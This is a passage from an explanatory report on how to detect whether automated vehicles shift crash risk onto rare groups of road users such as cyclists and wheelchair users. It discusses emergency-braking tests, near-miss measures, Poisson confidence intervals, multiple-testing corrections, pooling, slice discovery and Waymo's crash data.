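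Not every crash begins with a detection error, either. In *Impact of Pre-crash Scenarios on Cyclists' Crash Severities*, Amondi (2025) analysed reports of collisions between automated cars and cyclists. The car was stationary in about a third of them. It may still have made a mistake in some of those cases, such as stopping in a cycle lane, but better detection might not have prevented the collision.

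### Track tests of emergency braking

Testing a complete vehicle shows the combined effect of all these steps. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, runs such tests of automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes if a human driver fails to react to a hazard.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) assists a human driver. If it fails to react to a cyclist, the driver may still brake, and the cyclist is usually no worse off than near a car without AEB. A system that works badly for cyclists therefore tends to benefit them less than other road users without making them less safe, unless drivers rely on it and pay less attention. A driverless car has no driver to correct the same failure, so the failure could raise cyclists' risk above what they face from human drivers.

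IIHS began testing pedestrian AEB at night in 2022. Test vehicles drove at 12 to 37 mph toward an adult dummy that crossed the road or moved along its edge, in less light than a full moon gives. According to Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Evaluation* (2022), 12 of the first 23 vehicles earned only a basic score or no credit. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in both scenarios at every speed with both low and high beams.

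The dummy's clothing can also affect the result. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) tested three 2023 models as they approached a crossing dummy at 25 mph. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, in a pattern like the one on road workers' clothing. The study also varied the light on the crossing, up to the federally recommended 20 lux. The table gives the average speed reduction with low beams, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

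| Vehicle and added light | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy with reflective strips. The third vehicle, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run except one, when the dummy wore the strips and the car slowed by 82%. The failure is therefore not inherent in AEB. Kidd says that strips on moving joints help drivers recognise a person but probably confused the sensors. So these two systems performed worst with the clothing that most helps human drivers see a road worker. The dummy did not look quite like a road worker, because its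 strips were on black clothing instead of the usual bright orange or yellow.

The Honda had earned the second-highest rating in IIHS's regular night test, where the dummy wore a black shirt and blue trousers. In the clothing study, it hit the dummy in 84% of runs. The two tests differed in other ways, but a good rating with one standard dummy does not guarantee good performance for people who look different from it.

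Newer tests show that AEB has improved at night. Carscoops reports that in a 2025 test of four vehicles by the motoring organisation AAA, the systems avoided 60% of night-time collisions, up from none in 2019. A 2025 Toyota Camry avoided them all. AAA also found that high-visibility clothing sometimes made pedestrians harder to detect, according to Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025).

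Delivery vehicles seem to lag behind cars. In October, IIHS (2026) published its first crash-avoidance ratings for cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups, and many were marginal or poor. Two vans earned a good rating for avoiding pedestrians, so large vehicles can perform well.

### Emergency braking on real roads

A track test shows what a system can do in a few chosen situations. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) estimates how many crashes AEB prevents by comparing vehicles with and without it among models that offered it as an option. Pedestrian crash risk was 25% to 27% lower with AEB, and the risk of a crash that injured a pedestrian was 29% to 30% lower. But Cicchino found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with a speed limit of 50 mph or more, or when the vehicle was turning.

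The overall reduction is a poor measure of AEB's effect on unlit roads because only a small share of pedestrian crashes happen there. In the United States in 2020, dark, unlit roads accounted for 14% of pedestrian crashes but 36% of fatal ones. Suppose AEB prevents 32% of pedestrian crashes everywhere else and none on those roads. Total pedestrian crashes would still fall by 0.86 × 32%, or about 28%, even though people walking on unlit roads would get no benefit. If the same percentages applied to fatal crashes, these would fall by 0.64 × 32%, or only about 20%.

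*Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025) covers cyclists as well as pedestrians, using Swedish crashes from 2012 to 2022. The table gives the reduction in crash risk for cars whose AEB detects each group, with the margin of error at the 95% level.

| Conditions | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% (±10) | 20% (±10) |
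| Daylight | 20% (±12) | 20% (±12) |
| Darkness | 17% (±18) | 20% (±25) |
| Rain, fog or snow | 34% (±21) | 25% (±29) |
| Speed limit of 60 km/h or more | 20% (±29) | 43% (±28) |

The estimates for darkness are close to those for daylight, but the margins for darkness include zero. The Swedish figures do not separate lit streets from unlit roads, so they do not contradict Cicchino's result.

Amin and colleagues had no mileage data, so they estimated how much cars with and without cyclist AEB were driven from how often other vehicles hit them from behind, a method called quasi-induced exposure. Cars with cyclist AEB hit 379 cyclists and were hit from behind 786 times, a ratio of 0.48. For cars without it, the numbers were 2,959 and 4,898, a ratio of 0.60. The 20% reduction is the relative difference between these ratios. If sudden braking by AEB made other drivers 5% more likely to hit a car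 from behind, the real reduction would be about 16%.

Among the pedestrians and cyclists who were hit, injuries were about equally severe whether or not the car had AEB. Amin and colleagues suggest that the systems may have either avoided a collision or not braked at all. Another possibility is that AEB made some serious collisions minor and prevented some minor ones, leaving the mix of injuries much the same.

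Amin and colleagues contrast their results with earlier predictions that pedestrian AEB would reduce the risk of death by 84% to 87%. The two are not directly comparable, because the predictions are about deaths and the Swedish results are about crashes. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat simulated safety benefits as measured ones.

### Counting near misses

A fleet could drive for years without injuring a wheelchair user because it meets so few. Near misses are more common than injuries, so they can provide some evidence sooner. Researchers can define near misses in several ways.

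Time to collision is the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. If a car is 20 metres behind a cyclist and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 2 seconds. An analyst might record the lowest value in each encounter and count the encounters where it falls below a threshold.

Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the point where two paths cross and the other reaching it. If a car reaches that point one second after a pedestrian has left it, the post-encroachment time is one second, even if the two were never on course to collide. Passing distance is more useful for overtaking. A car can pass a cyclist with only half a metre to spare without the time to collision ever being short, because the two are moving in parallel.

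Whether near misses predict injuries depends on how often a near miss turns into an injury:

injuries = near misses × injuries per near miss

Suppose human drivers have 1,000 near misses with cyclists over a certain mileage, and one in 500 ends in an injury, causing two injuries. An automated fleet that brakes late but very reliably might have 2,000 near misses over the same mileage, with one in 2,000 ending in an injury. Judged by near misses, the fleet would look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, even though it caused one injury instead of two. A fleet that rarely comes close to anyone but does not brake at all when it fails could look safer than human drivers and still injure more people.

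The conversion rate may also vary between groups. A close encounter with a child who changes direction suddenly may be more likely to end in a collision than one with an adult at the same distance. Before using near misses in place of injuries, researchers would need to show that the two rise and fall together for the group in question. This is hardest to show for the rare groups that would benefit most, because they have few injuries to check against.

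In the Tempe crash, none of the paths that the software predicted for the woman entered the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact. If she had walked a little faster and escaped, a near-miss count based on those predictions might not have included her. Analysts should therefore calculate near-miss measures afterwards from people's actual positions.

### Close calls reported in 2026

In late August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell on a crossing in San Francisco as a Waymo car started to move from a stop sign. Her father rushed forward with a stroller, and the car stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away, according to *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026). He believes the car could easily have killed her. Waymo says its sensors had detected the pedestrians and the car had already stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

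The distance alone cannot settle the disagreement. If the car was still approaching the girl at 5 mph when it was 4 metres away, the time to collision was about 1.8 seconds, but if it was standing still, they were not on course to collide. The car's logs should show which account is right.

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that reviewed records and videos of hundreds of incidents with Waymo cars. San Francisco residents described close calls involving cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

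Neither the number of incidents nor Waymo's reply shows how much risk any of these groups faces. Nobody knows how many close calls went unreported, and The Frisc's *Cruise Robotaxis Were Banned From SF Streets* reports that many unusual incidents with robotaxis are never recorded. Some groups may also be less likely to complain, just as some are less likely to call the police after a crash. Dividing incidents by rides does not help much, since most rides may involve no close encounter with a wheelchair user. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers would also require data on human drivers' close calls, which people may report less often because an ordinary car has no company name on its side.

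Arizona lawmakers proposed a bill requiring companies to report near misses to regulators, but it failed. Such reports would be more useful than scattered complaints if the law defined a near miss precisely and required companies to report how many encounters their cars had.

Reports without a denominator can still reveal a specific fault. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Texas officials documented at least 19 cases in one school year in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, some while children were getting on or off. Nineteen cases would be a rate of 1% if the cars had met 1,900 stopped buses, but 0.01% if they had met 190,000. Waymo recalled the software, and nobody needed to know the rate for it to do so.

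## How can harm to a rare group be detected from few events?

Suppose a city knows exactly how far an automated fleet has driven, and the fleet has injured two wheelchair users. Human drivers would have injured one on average over the same distance. The fleet may have doubled the risk, but a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would injure two or more wheelchair users 26% of the time by chance, so a count of two is weak evidence of a risk shift.

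### Chance in small counts

Statisticians usually describe counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution. If injuries over a certain distance average μ in the long run, the probability of seeing exactly n of them is

P(n) = μ^n × e^(−μ) / n!

When the expected number of injuries, μ, is 1, there is a 37% chance of no injuries, 37% of one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more.

An analyst usually knows n and wants to estimate μ. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* shows how to calculate an exact 95% confidence interval for μ. After six events, the interval runs from 2.20, the value of μ at which six or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time, to 13.06, the value at which six or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. A fleet that injured six cyclists in 24 million miles therefore has an estimated rate of 0.25 per million miles, with an interval from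 0.09 to 0.54.

| Injuries observed | 95% interval for the long-run average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 |
| 6 | 2.20 to 13.06 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 |
| 30 | 20.24 to 42.83 |

A common shortcut for a 95% confidence interval is to take the count plus or minus about twice its square root. For six events this gives 1.2 to 10.8, which is too low at both ends, and for zero events it gives an interval of zero width. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (Porter, 2025) compares several methods and recommends Garwood's exact interval. Waymo also uses exact Poisson intervals for its crash rates. Because counts are whole numbers, these intervals are slightly cautious and contain the true value somewhat more than 95% of the time.

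The Poisson model assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that software updates and changing surroundings can break these assumptions, though the model may still be a useful approximation. Three injuries in the same crash are not independent events, so it is safer to count crashes than injured people.

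### After zero injuries

When a fleet has injured nobody in a group, the highest plausible average number of injuries, μ, is the one that would produce zero injuries only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−μ) = 0.05 gives μ = 3.00, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who report no complications. After 300 operations without a death, the risk could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. The table above gives 3.69 instead of 3.00 because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at the upper end.

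By the same rule, to show that it is safer than human drivers, a fleet must drive without an injury for the distance over which human drivers would have caused three. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, cites an early calculation for the United States that required 99% confidence, which raises the three to 4.6. An automated car would have had to drive 725,000 miles without a crash, or 300 million miles without a fatal one. Those figures cover all road users. For a group involved in 2% of fatal crashes, the required distance without a fatal crash involving that group would be 15 billion miles.

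These upper bounds can mislead when compared or added. If one fleet has driven 10 million miles and another 100 million, both without an injury, their bounds on the injury rate differ by a factor of ten only because of the mileage. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism. If a fleet has injured nobody in any of ten groups, the ten bounds add up to 30 injuries, but the bound for all ten groups together is still 3.

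### How many miles would reveal a doubling of risk?

In a hypothetical city, human drivers injure 0.25 cyclists per million miles, or an average of ten in 40 million miles. An analyst wants an alarm that a fleet as safe as human drivers would set off less than 5% of the time over that distance. The lowest threshold that meets this requirement is 16 injuries, which such a fleet would reach 4.9% of the time. A fleet with double the risk would injure 20 cyclists on average and reach the threshold about 84% of the time. This 84% chance of detecting the doubled risk is the power of the test, and statisticians usually aim for at least 80%.

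The table shows roughly how much driving is needed to detect increases of different sizes with 80% power. The last column is for a group that human drivers injure one-fiftieth as often, at 0.005 per million miles.

| True increase in risk | Injuries expected from human drivers | Miles needed for cyclists | Miles needed for the rarer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the benchmark | 3 | 12 million | 600 million |
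| Double | 10 | 40 million | 2 billion |
| 50% higher | 30 | 120 million | 6 billion |
| 20% higher | 165 | 660 million | 33 billion |

Two billion miles is about seven times the 271 million that Waymo had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. A test for the rarer group is almost useless with 40 million miles. Human drivers would injure an average of 0.2 people over that distance, so the alarm would have to be set at two injuries. A fleet that doubled the risk would set it off 6% of the time and would most likely injure nobody. By the rule of three, zero injuries in 40 million miles would still be compatible with a risk 15 times the benchmark.

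The benchmark for a rare group can also be uncertain. Waymo explains that the smaller population determines most of the uncertainty in a comparison. In its example of airbag crashes, human mileage beyond 100 million made almost no difference to the interval. But at 0.005 injuries per million miles, 100 million human miles would produce half an injury on average, and 5 billion would produce only about 25, with an interval from 16 to 37. An analyst who treats that benchmark as exact will overstate how certain the comparison is.

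Researchers can get larger counts by using near misses, but only if near misses turn into injuries at a known rate for that group.

### When a test finds no significant increase

Suppose human drivers would have injured four people in a group and the fleet injured seven. An equally safe fleet would injure seven or more 11% of the time, so the increase is not significant at the 5% level. Dividing the 95% confidence interval for seven injuries by four puts the fleet's risk between 0.7 and 3.6 times that of human drivers. An operator could truthfully report no significant increase even though the data are compatible with more than three times the risk.

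Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect is a well-known mistake in medical research. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, called it a far greater problem than overrating small but significant results. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*, found that it was still common in reports of randomised trials.

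A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The ordinary test assumes that the fleet is no more dangerous until the data show otherwise, so having little data favours the operator. In a non-inferiority test, the operator must show that any increase in risk is smaller than a margin. The European Medicines Agency recommends setting the margin before a drug trial starts, and requires the whole 95% interval to fall on the acceptable side of it. The agency says the margin must suit the clinical situation but gives no rule for choosing one. Its later draft guideline covers comparisons of risk as well as effectiveness.

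Suppose a city sets the margin at 1.5 times the benchmark, and human drivers would have injured ten cyclists. A fleet that injured eight would fail, because its interval extends to 15.8 injuries, or 1.58 times the benchmark. To pass, a fleet could injure at most seven. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would pass only 22% of the time, while one that halved the risk would pass 87% of the time.

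An equally safe fleet would need about 170 million miles to have an 80% chance of passing the test for cyclists, and more than 8 billion for the group one-fiftieth as common. Even with no injuries, it would need about 490 million miles to pass for the rarer group. If a city required this proof for every small group before allowing any driverless cars, it would in effect ban them, including fleets that make everyone safer. The ordinary test, however, will almost never detect harm to the smallest groups.

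### False alarms from many groups and repeated checks

Checking more groups creates more chances for a false alarm. If an analyst tests 20 groups at the 5% level, and the fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers for all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the analyst tests each group at the 0.25% level. In the cyclist example, this raises the alarm threshold from 16 injuries to 21 and lowers the chance of detecting a doubled risk from 84% to 44%.

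The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni's because it aims to limit the share of reported findings that are false, rather than the chance of any false finding. The analyst ranks the groups from smallest to largest p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce each result. With five groups and a 5% limit, the analyst compares the p-values in order with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, finds the last one under its threshold, and reports that group and every group ranked before it. If the p-values were 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.60, this method would report three groups and Bonferroni's would report only one.

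Another safeguard is to check each finding on fresh data. The group with the largest apparent increase was probably unlucky as well as more at risk, so its increase will usually shrink in a second sample. Repantis, Gawde and Singh tested this in *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), using audits of a language model's errors. When they shuffled the errors to remove any real patterns, the Benjamini–Hochberg method with a 10% limit still found at least one pattern in about 5% to 7% of runs. Requiring the pattern to reappear in a second set of examples reduced this to about 1.5%.

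Repantis and colleagues also measured how often their procedure, which includes the same second check, would miss a real difference. In simulated audits of 115 to 160 examples, it confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points in less than 10% of simulations. It detected differences in about 80% of simulations only when they reached 36 to 47 points. An audit of that size could easily find no problem groups when several exist.

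Checking the same group repeatedly causes false alarms too. In the cyclist example, an analyst might test once after 40 million miles and again after 80 million. If the fleet were as safe as human drivers, the chance of a false alarm would be about 5% at the first check and about 7% across both checks. For large counts and a two-sided 5% test, the chance is about 14% after five equally spaced checks and 19% after ten, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue indefinitely.

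Waymo updates its safety figures regularly, so anyone who tests each update for every group faces both problems. Repeated checks can also favour an operator that waits for a good result and announces it. A city could prevent this by fixing the dates of the checks in advance and dividing the 5% among them, for example 1% for each of five checks. Each check would have less power, but the city would not have to wait years to look at the data.

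### Borrowing information from other groups

A group with one or two injuries provides little evidence about its own risk, but other groups' results may help. If a fleet has halved injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, it has probably reduced injuries to wheelchair users as well. Partial pooling uses this information by moving each group's estimate towards the average, with larger adjustments for groups that have less data. In a simple version,

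pooled ratio = (observed + k × m) / (expected + k)

Here "expected" is the number of injuries human drivers would have caused, m is the fleet's overall ratio of injuries to that number, and k is the weight given to the average. In the table, m is 0.5 and k is 4.

| Group | Expected | Observed | Raw ratio | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians on foot | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Cyclists | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
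| Motorcyclists | 9 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Wheelchair users | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.80 |

Pooling hardly changes the estimates for the first three groups, but it turns an estimated doubling of risk for wheelchair users into a 20% reduction. The pooled estimate is much closer to the truth if the fleet actually halved their risk and was unlucky, but if the fleet doubled it, pooling hides harm to the only group the fleet made less safe. In that case, the pooled 95% interval of 0.22 to 1.75 would exclude the true ratio of 2. The unpooled interval of 0.24 to 7.2 would include it but is far less precise.

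More data would reduce the problem. With 20 injuries where human drivers would have caused 10, the pooled ratio would be 1.57. The result also depends on k, which analysts usually estimate from how much the groups' ratios differ beyond what chance would produce. A handful of groups is too few to estimate it well.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback's *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues for using outside information when an event has not yet occurred, and warns that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations. Insurers use a form of pooling called credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies to automated cars. Insurers can tolerate some errors for small groups if premiums are right overall, but those errors matter most when detecting a risk shift.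 An analyst should therefore publish the raw ratio beside the pooled one, and avoid pooling a group if there is a specific reason to expect a different result, such as a detector never trained on wheelchairs.

### Testing rare groups on purpose

Researchers can make encounters with a rare group a much larger share of a test than they are on public roads. Suppose 2% of a fleet's encounters with cyclists happen at night. A random sample of 2,000 encounters would include about 40 at night. If the software fails in 4% of night-time encounters, the sample would contain one or two night-time failures. Testing 1,000 encounters by day and 1,000 by night would produce about 40 night-time failures.

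A test that overrepresents night driving gives too high an overall failure rate if the software fails more often at night. Zhao and colleagues give the standard correction, which is to multiply each condition's failure rate by its share of real driving and add the results. If the software fails in 0.5% of daytime encounters and 4% of night-time ones, a test split evenly between day and night has an overall rate of 2.25%. If only 2% of real driving is at night, the corrected rate is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 4%, or 0.57%. The night-time rate needs no such correction, provided the encounters tested resemble real ones at night.

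Targeted tests are not always better at finding faults. Suppose a developer divides driving into 100 kinds of situation and tests them all equally. If a fault occurs only in a situation that makes up 0.1% of real driving, equal testing covers that situation ten times as often as random driving would, but if the situation makes up 10% of driving, equal testing covers it only a tenth as often. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is better in general. Harm to rare groups, however, usually resembles the first case, where equal testing provides more coverage.

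Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, tried targeted sampling on 1,000 street images. The method scored each image for features such as darkness, small pedestrians or people close to vehicles, then selected the 200 highest-scoring images. In 98.5% of those, the detector missed at least one pedestrian and the image had at least one risky feature, compared with 34% of a random sample of 200.

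This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because only 366 of the 1,000 images had any risky feature. A random sample would therefore score about 37% even if the detector missed someone in every image. The detector also missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the targeted images (87%) than in the random ones (96%). One likely reason is that the method used a detector's output to find small or partly hidden pedestrians, so an image in which it detected nobody would get no points for having such pedestrians. Hüger notes that these automatic tags may share the tested detector's weaknesses.

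The collection also contained only two night images, and the targeted method selected both. Learning more about pedestrians at night would have required recording more images.

### Simulated encounters

Simulation can supply encounters with rare groups without endangering anyone. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a test of the planning software in Autoware Universe, a public driving system, over about 6,000 simulated episodes. The estimated crash rate was 4.16 per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the rate for human drivers. With so many crashes, researchers could compare groups of road users quickly. But the simulator gave the software the true positions of surrounding objects, so this test could not reveal a group that the sensors tend to miss.

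Running more simulations makes an estimate more precise but not necessarily more accurate. Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between simulated and real results into chance variation in the simulation, chance variation in the real data, and bias in the simulator. More runs reduce only the first. In their invented example, 17 near misses in 500 real encounters give a rate of 3.4%, while 50,000 simulated encounters give 2.8%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 3.0%. That narrow interval applies only to the simulator's rate. With 500 real encounters, the rate on the road could plausibly be from about 2% to 5%.

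Checking a simulator against reality is hardest for rare groups. To simulate an encounter with a wheelchair user, a developer needs to know how wheelchairs appear in each sensor's data and how their users move through traffic. If real examples are scarce, the simulated wheelchair user may behave like a slow pedestrian, and the car's good results in simulation may not carry over to real wheelchair users. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce test driving, concludes that validation will probably still depend partly on field tests.

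### Groups nobody has labelled

The methods so far require an analyst to know which groups to compare. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied systems that fail on groups nobody has labelled. They use the term "hidden stratification" for cases where a single label, such as "fracture", covers several kinds of case on which the system performs differently.

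One study looked for hidden groups in three ways. In the first, a radiologist added more detailed labels to the test images for a model that detects hip fractures. The model had found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but the new labels showed that it found only 90% of the 38 subtle ones, missing about four. The Poisson interval for four events runs from 1.1 to 10.2, so the true miss rate for subtle fractures could be anywhere from 3% to 27%. The difference from the overall miss rate of 1.9% is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

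The second way was to have a radiologist look for patterns in a model's mistakes. This revealed a more dangerous problem in a model that detects collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. Many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

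The pneumothorax model had apparently learned to recognise the drain used in treatment as well as the disease itself. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test images had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who had already been treated. Untreated patients are in much more danger and would benefit most from detection. A cyclist detector could fail similarly if it learned to rely on helmets. It would score well in a city where most cyclists wear helmets, but miss more of those who don't.

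The third way was to let an algorithm search for groups. Before a model gives its answer, it turns each image into a list of numbers summarising the features it has extracted. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to group images with similar lists, then compared the clusters with the most and fewest errors. For pneumothorax, only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A doctor comparing the two clusters could probably have spotted the difference. The same method did not work on a set of bone X-rays. The researchers already knew that the model did worse on images of degenerative joint disease, but the clustering did not separate those images from the others.

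### How well do algorithms find hidden groups?

Researchers now call this kind of search slice discovery, where a slice is any subset of the data. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a subset whose average error exceeds the overall average by at least a chosen amount. The examples in the slice should also be similar enough that a person can interpret it. The search needs data the model was not trained on, because a modern model makes few mistakes on its training examples.

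Researchers test these methods on data where they already know which groups a model fails, and check whether the methods can recover those groups. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four image collections. For each known group, the score was the fraction of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster that belonged to that group.

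| Method | Birds on unusual backgrounds | Faces with unusual features | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | Rare combinations of digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Simple clustering | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

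The ten most typical images in a cluster can make it seem to match a known group better than it does. For Domino on the bird images, about half of the top ten belonged to the known group, but only 5% of the whole cluster did. An error rate calculated for that cluster would therefore mostly reflect errors on other birds.

Konforti and colleagues' method, CB-SLICE, did much better, but the comparison is not entirely equal because the other scores in the table are for ordinary networks. CB-SLICE works only with networks that first predict named features, such as hair colour or background, and then use those features to choose an answer. It groups mistakes by the features the network got wrong. When the researchers ran the older methods on the same kind of network, CB-SLICE still had the highest score in almost every comparison.

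Its main limitation is that someone must choose and label the features. If no label in a set of street images mentions wheelchairs, the method cannot directly link a group of errors to them. Methods that cluster a network's internal summaries do not need such labels, but they have a weakness that *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes as a paradox. Training makes a network ignore differences that seem irrelevant to its task, so clustering may not reveal a difference that causes errors.

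The researchers in these tests also knew which groups they were looking for, so they could pick the cluster that best matched each one. An auditor of a new system doesn't know this and has to judge which clusters reflect a real weakness. Searching many clusters for the worst one creates the same false alarms as testing many named groups, so any finding needs to be checked on new data. That check requires more examples of a group that may already be scarce.

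Ordinary records do not reliably identify the groups for which an AI system fails. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises testing systems separately on relevant subsets, which requires records that identify them. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always follow recorded categories. In the clustering study by Bissoto and colleagues, for example, some of the weakest-performing groups matched no label. Using both recorded categories and clustering makes sense, since each can find groups that the other misses.

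Neither method can find a group that is absent from the test data. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a cargo bike carrying children, a random test set of 5,000 encounters has a 61% chance of containing none, and a detector that misses every such bike could then get a perfect score. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single example would not form a cluster. A group can also be present in the images but missing from the labels. If annotators overlook a person whom the detector also misses, the test records no error for any algorithm to find.

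Someone therefore has to think of the missing group and collect examples of it. Hüger asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, to suggest dangerous conditions for pedestrians, then reviewed the list by hand. Hüger had to leave out one suggestion, pedestrians at crossings, because they could not be identified reliably from the available image data. Asking wheelchair users or road workers about their close calls might produce better suggestions. Researchers would still need to film enough encounters to test them, as Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau did with volunteers in a car park.

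## What do driverless-car crash records show for people outside the car?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, enough to measure results separately for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo counted seven injury crashes involving pedestrians, and estimates that human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance in the same places. Cyclists and motorcyclists also had far fewer injury crashes than expected, so there is no sign that Waymo has shifted risk onto any of these three groups as a whole.

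| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Observed | Reduction (95% interval) | Share of expected | Share of observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84% to 97%) | 9% | 4% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74% to 94%) | 6% | 5% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% (63% to 92%) | 4% | 4% |
| Between vehicles, at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% (94% to 98%) | 39% | 8% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% (36% to 58%) | 17% | 48% |
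| All types, including those not shown | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) | 100% | 100% |

The intervals ignore uncertainty in the human benchmark, so they are somewhat too narrow. For cyclists, the exact interval for nine crashes runs from 4.1 to 17.1, which is 74% to 94% below the benchmark of 65.

The smallest gain shown is in front-to-rear crashes between vehicles, which make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind. The gains are therefore unequal, but people inside vehicles seem to have gained the least.

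Federal crash reports give only the worst injury in each crash, so each row counts crashes, and a crash that hurts two cyclists counts once. A bruise also counts as much as a broken spine. Waymo separately reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about three instead of 58, but its charts do not split these crashes by type of road user. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone.

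### How Waymo estimates what human drivers would have done

The expected numbers depend on a benchmark that Waymo builds from state police records and estimates of vehicle miles. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways. Waymo divides the number of vehicles in injury crashes by the miles driven.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because a fleet's record has one entry for each of its own cars that crashes. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing crashes by miles driven would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they do when measured the same way as the fleet.

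Waymo next adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its outskirts, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre, so they average three overall. If a robotaxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is five, which is what human drivers would average with the same mix of locations.

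Finally, Waymo applies its uniform 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. The correction can be wrong for a particular group, but it does not explain the reductions here. Without it, the expected crashes would be 63 for pedestrians, 44 for cyclists and 29 for motorcyclists, and the reductions would still be 89%, 80% and 73%.

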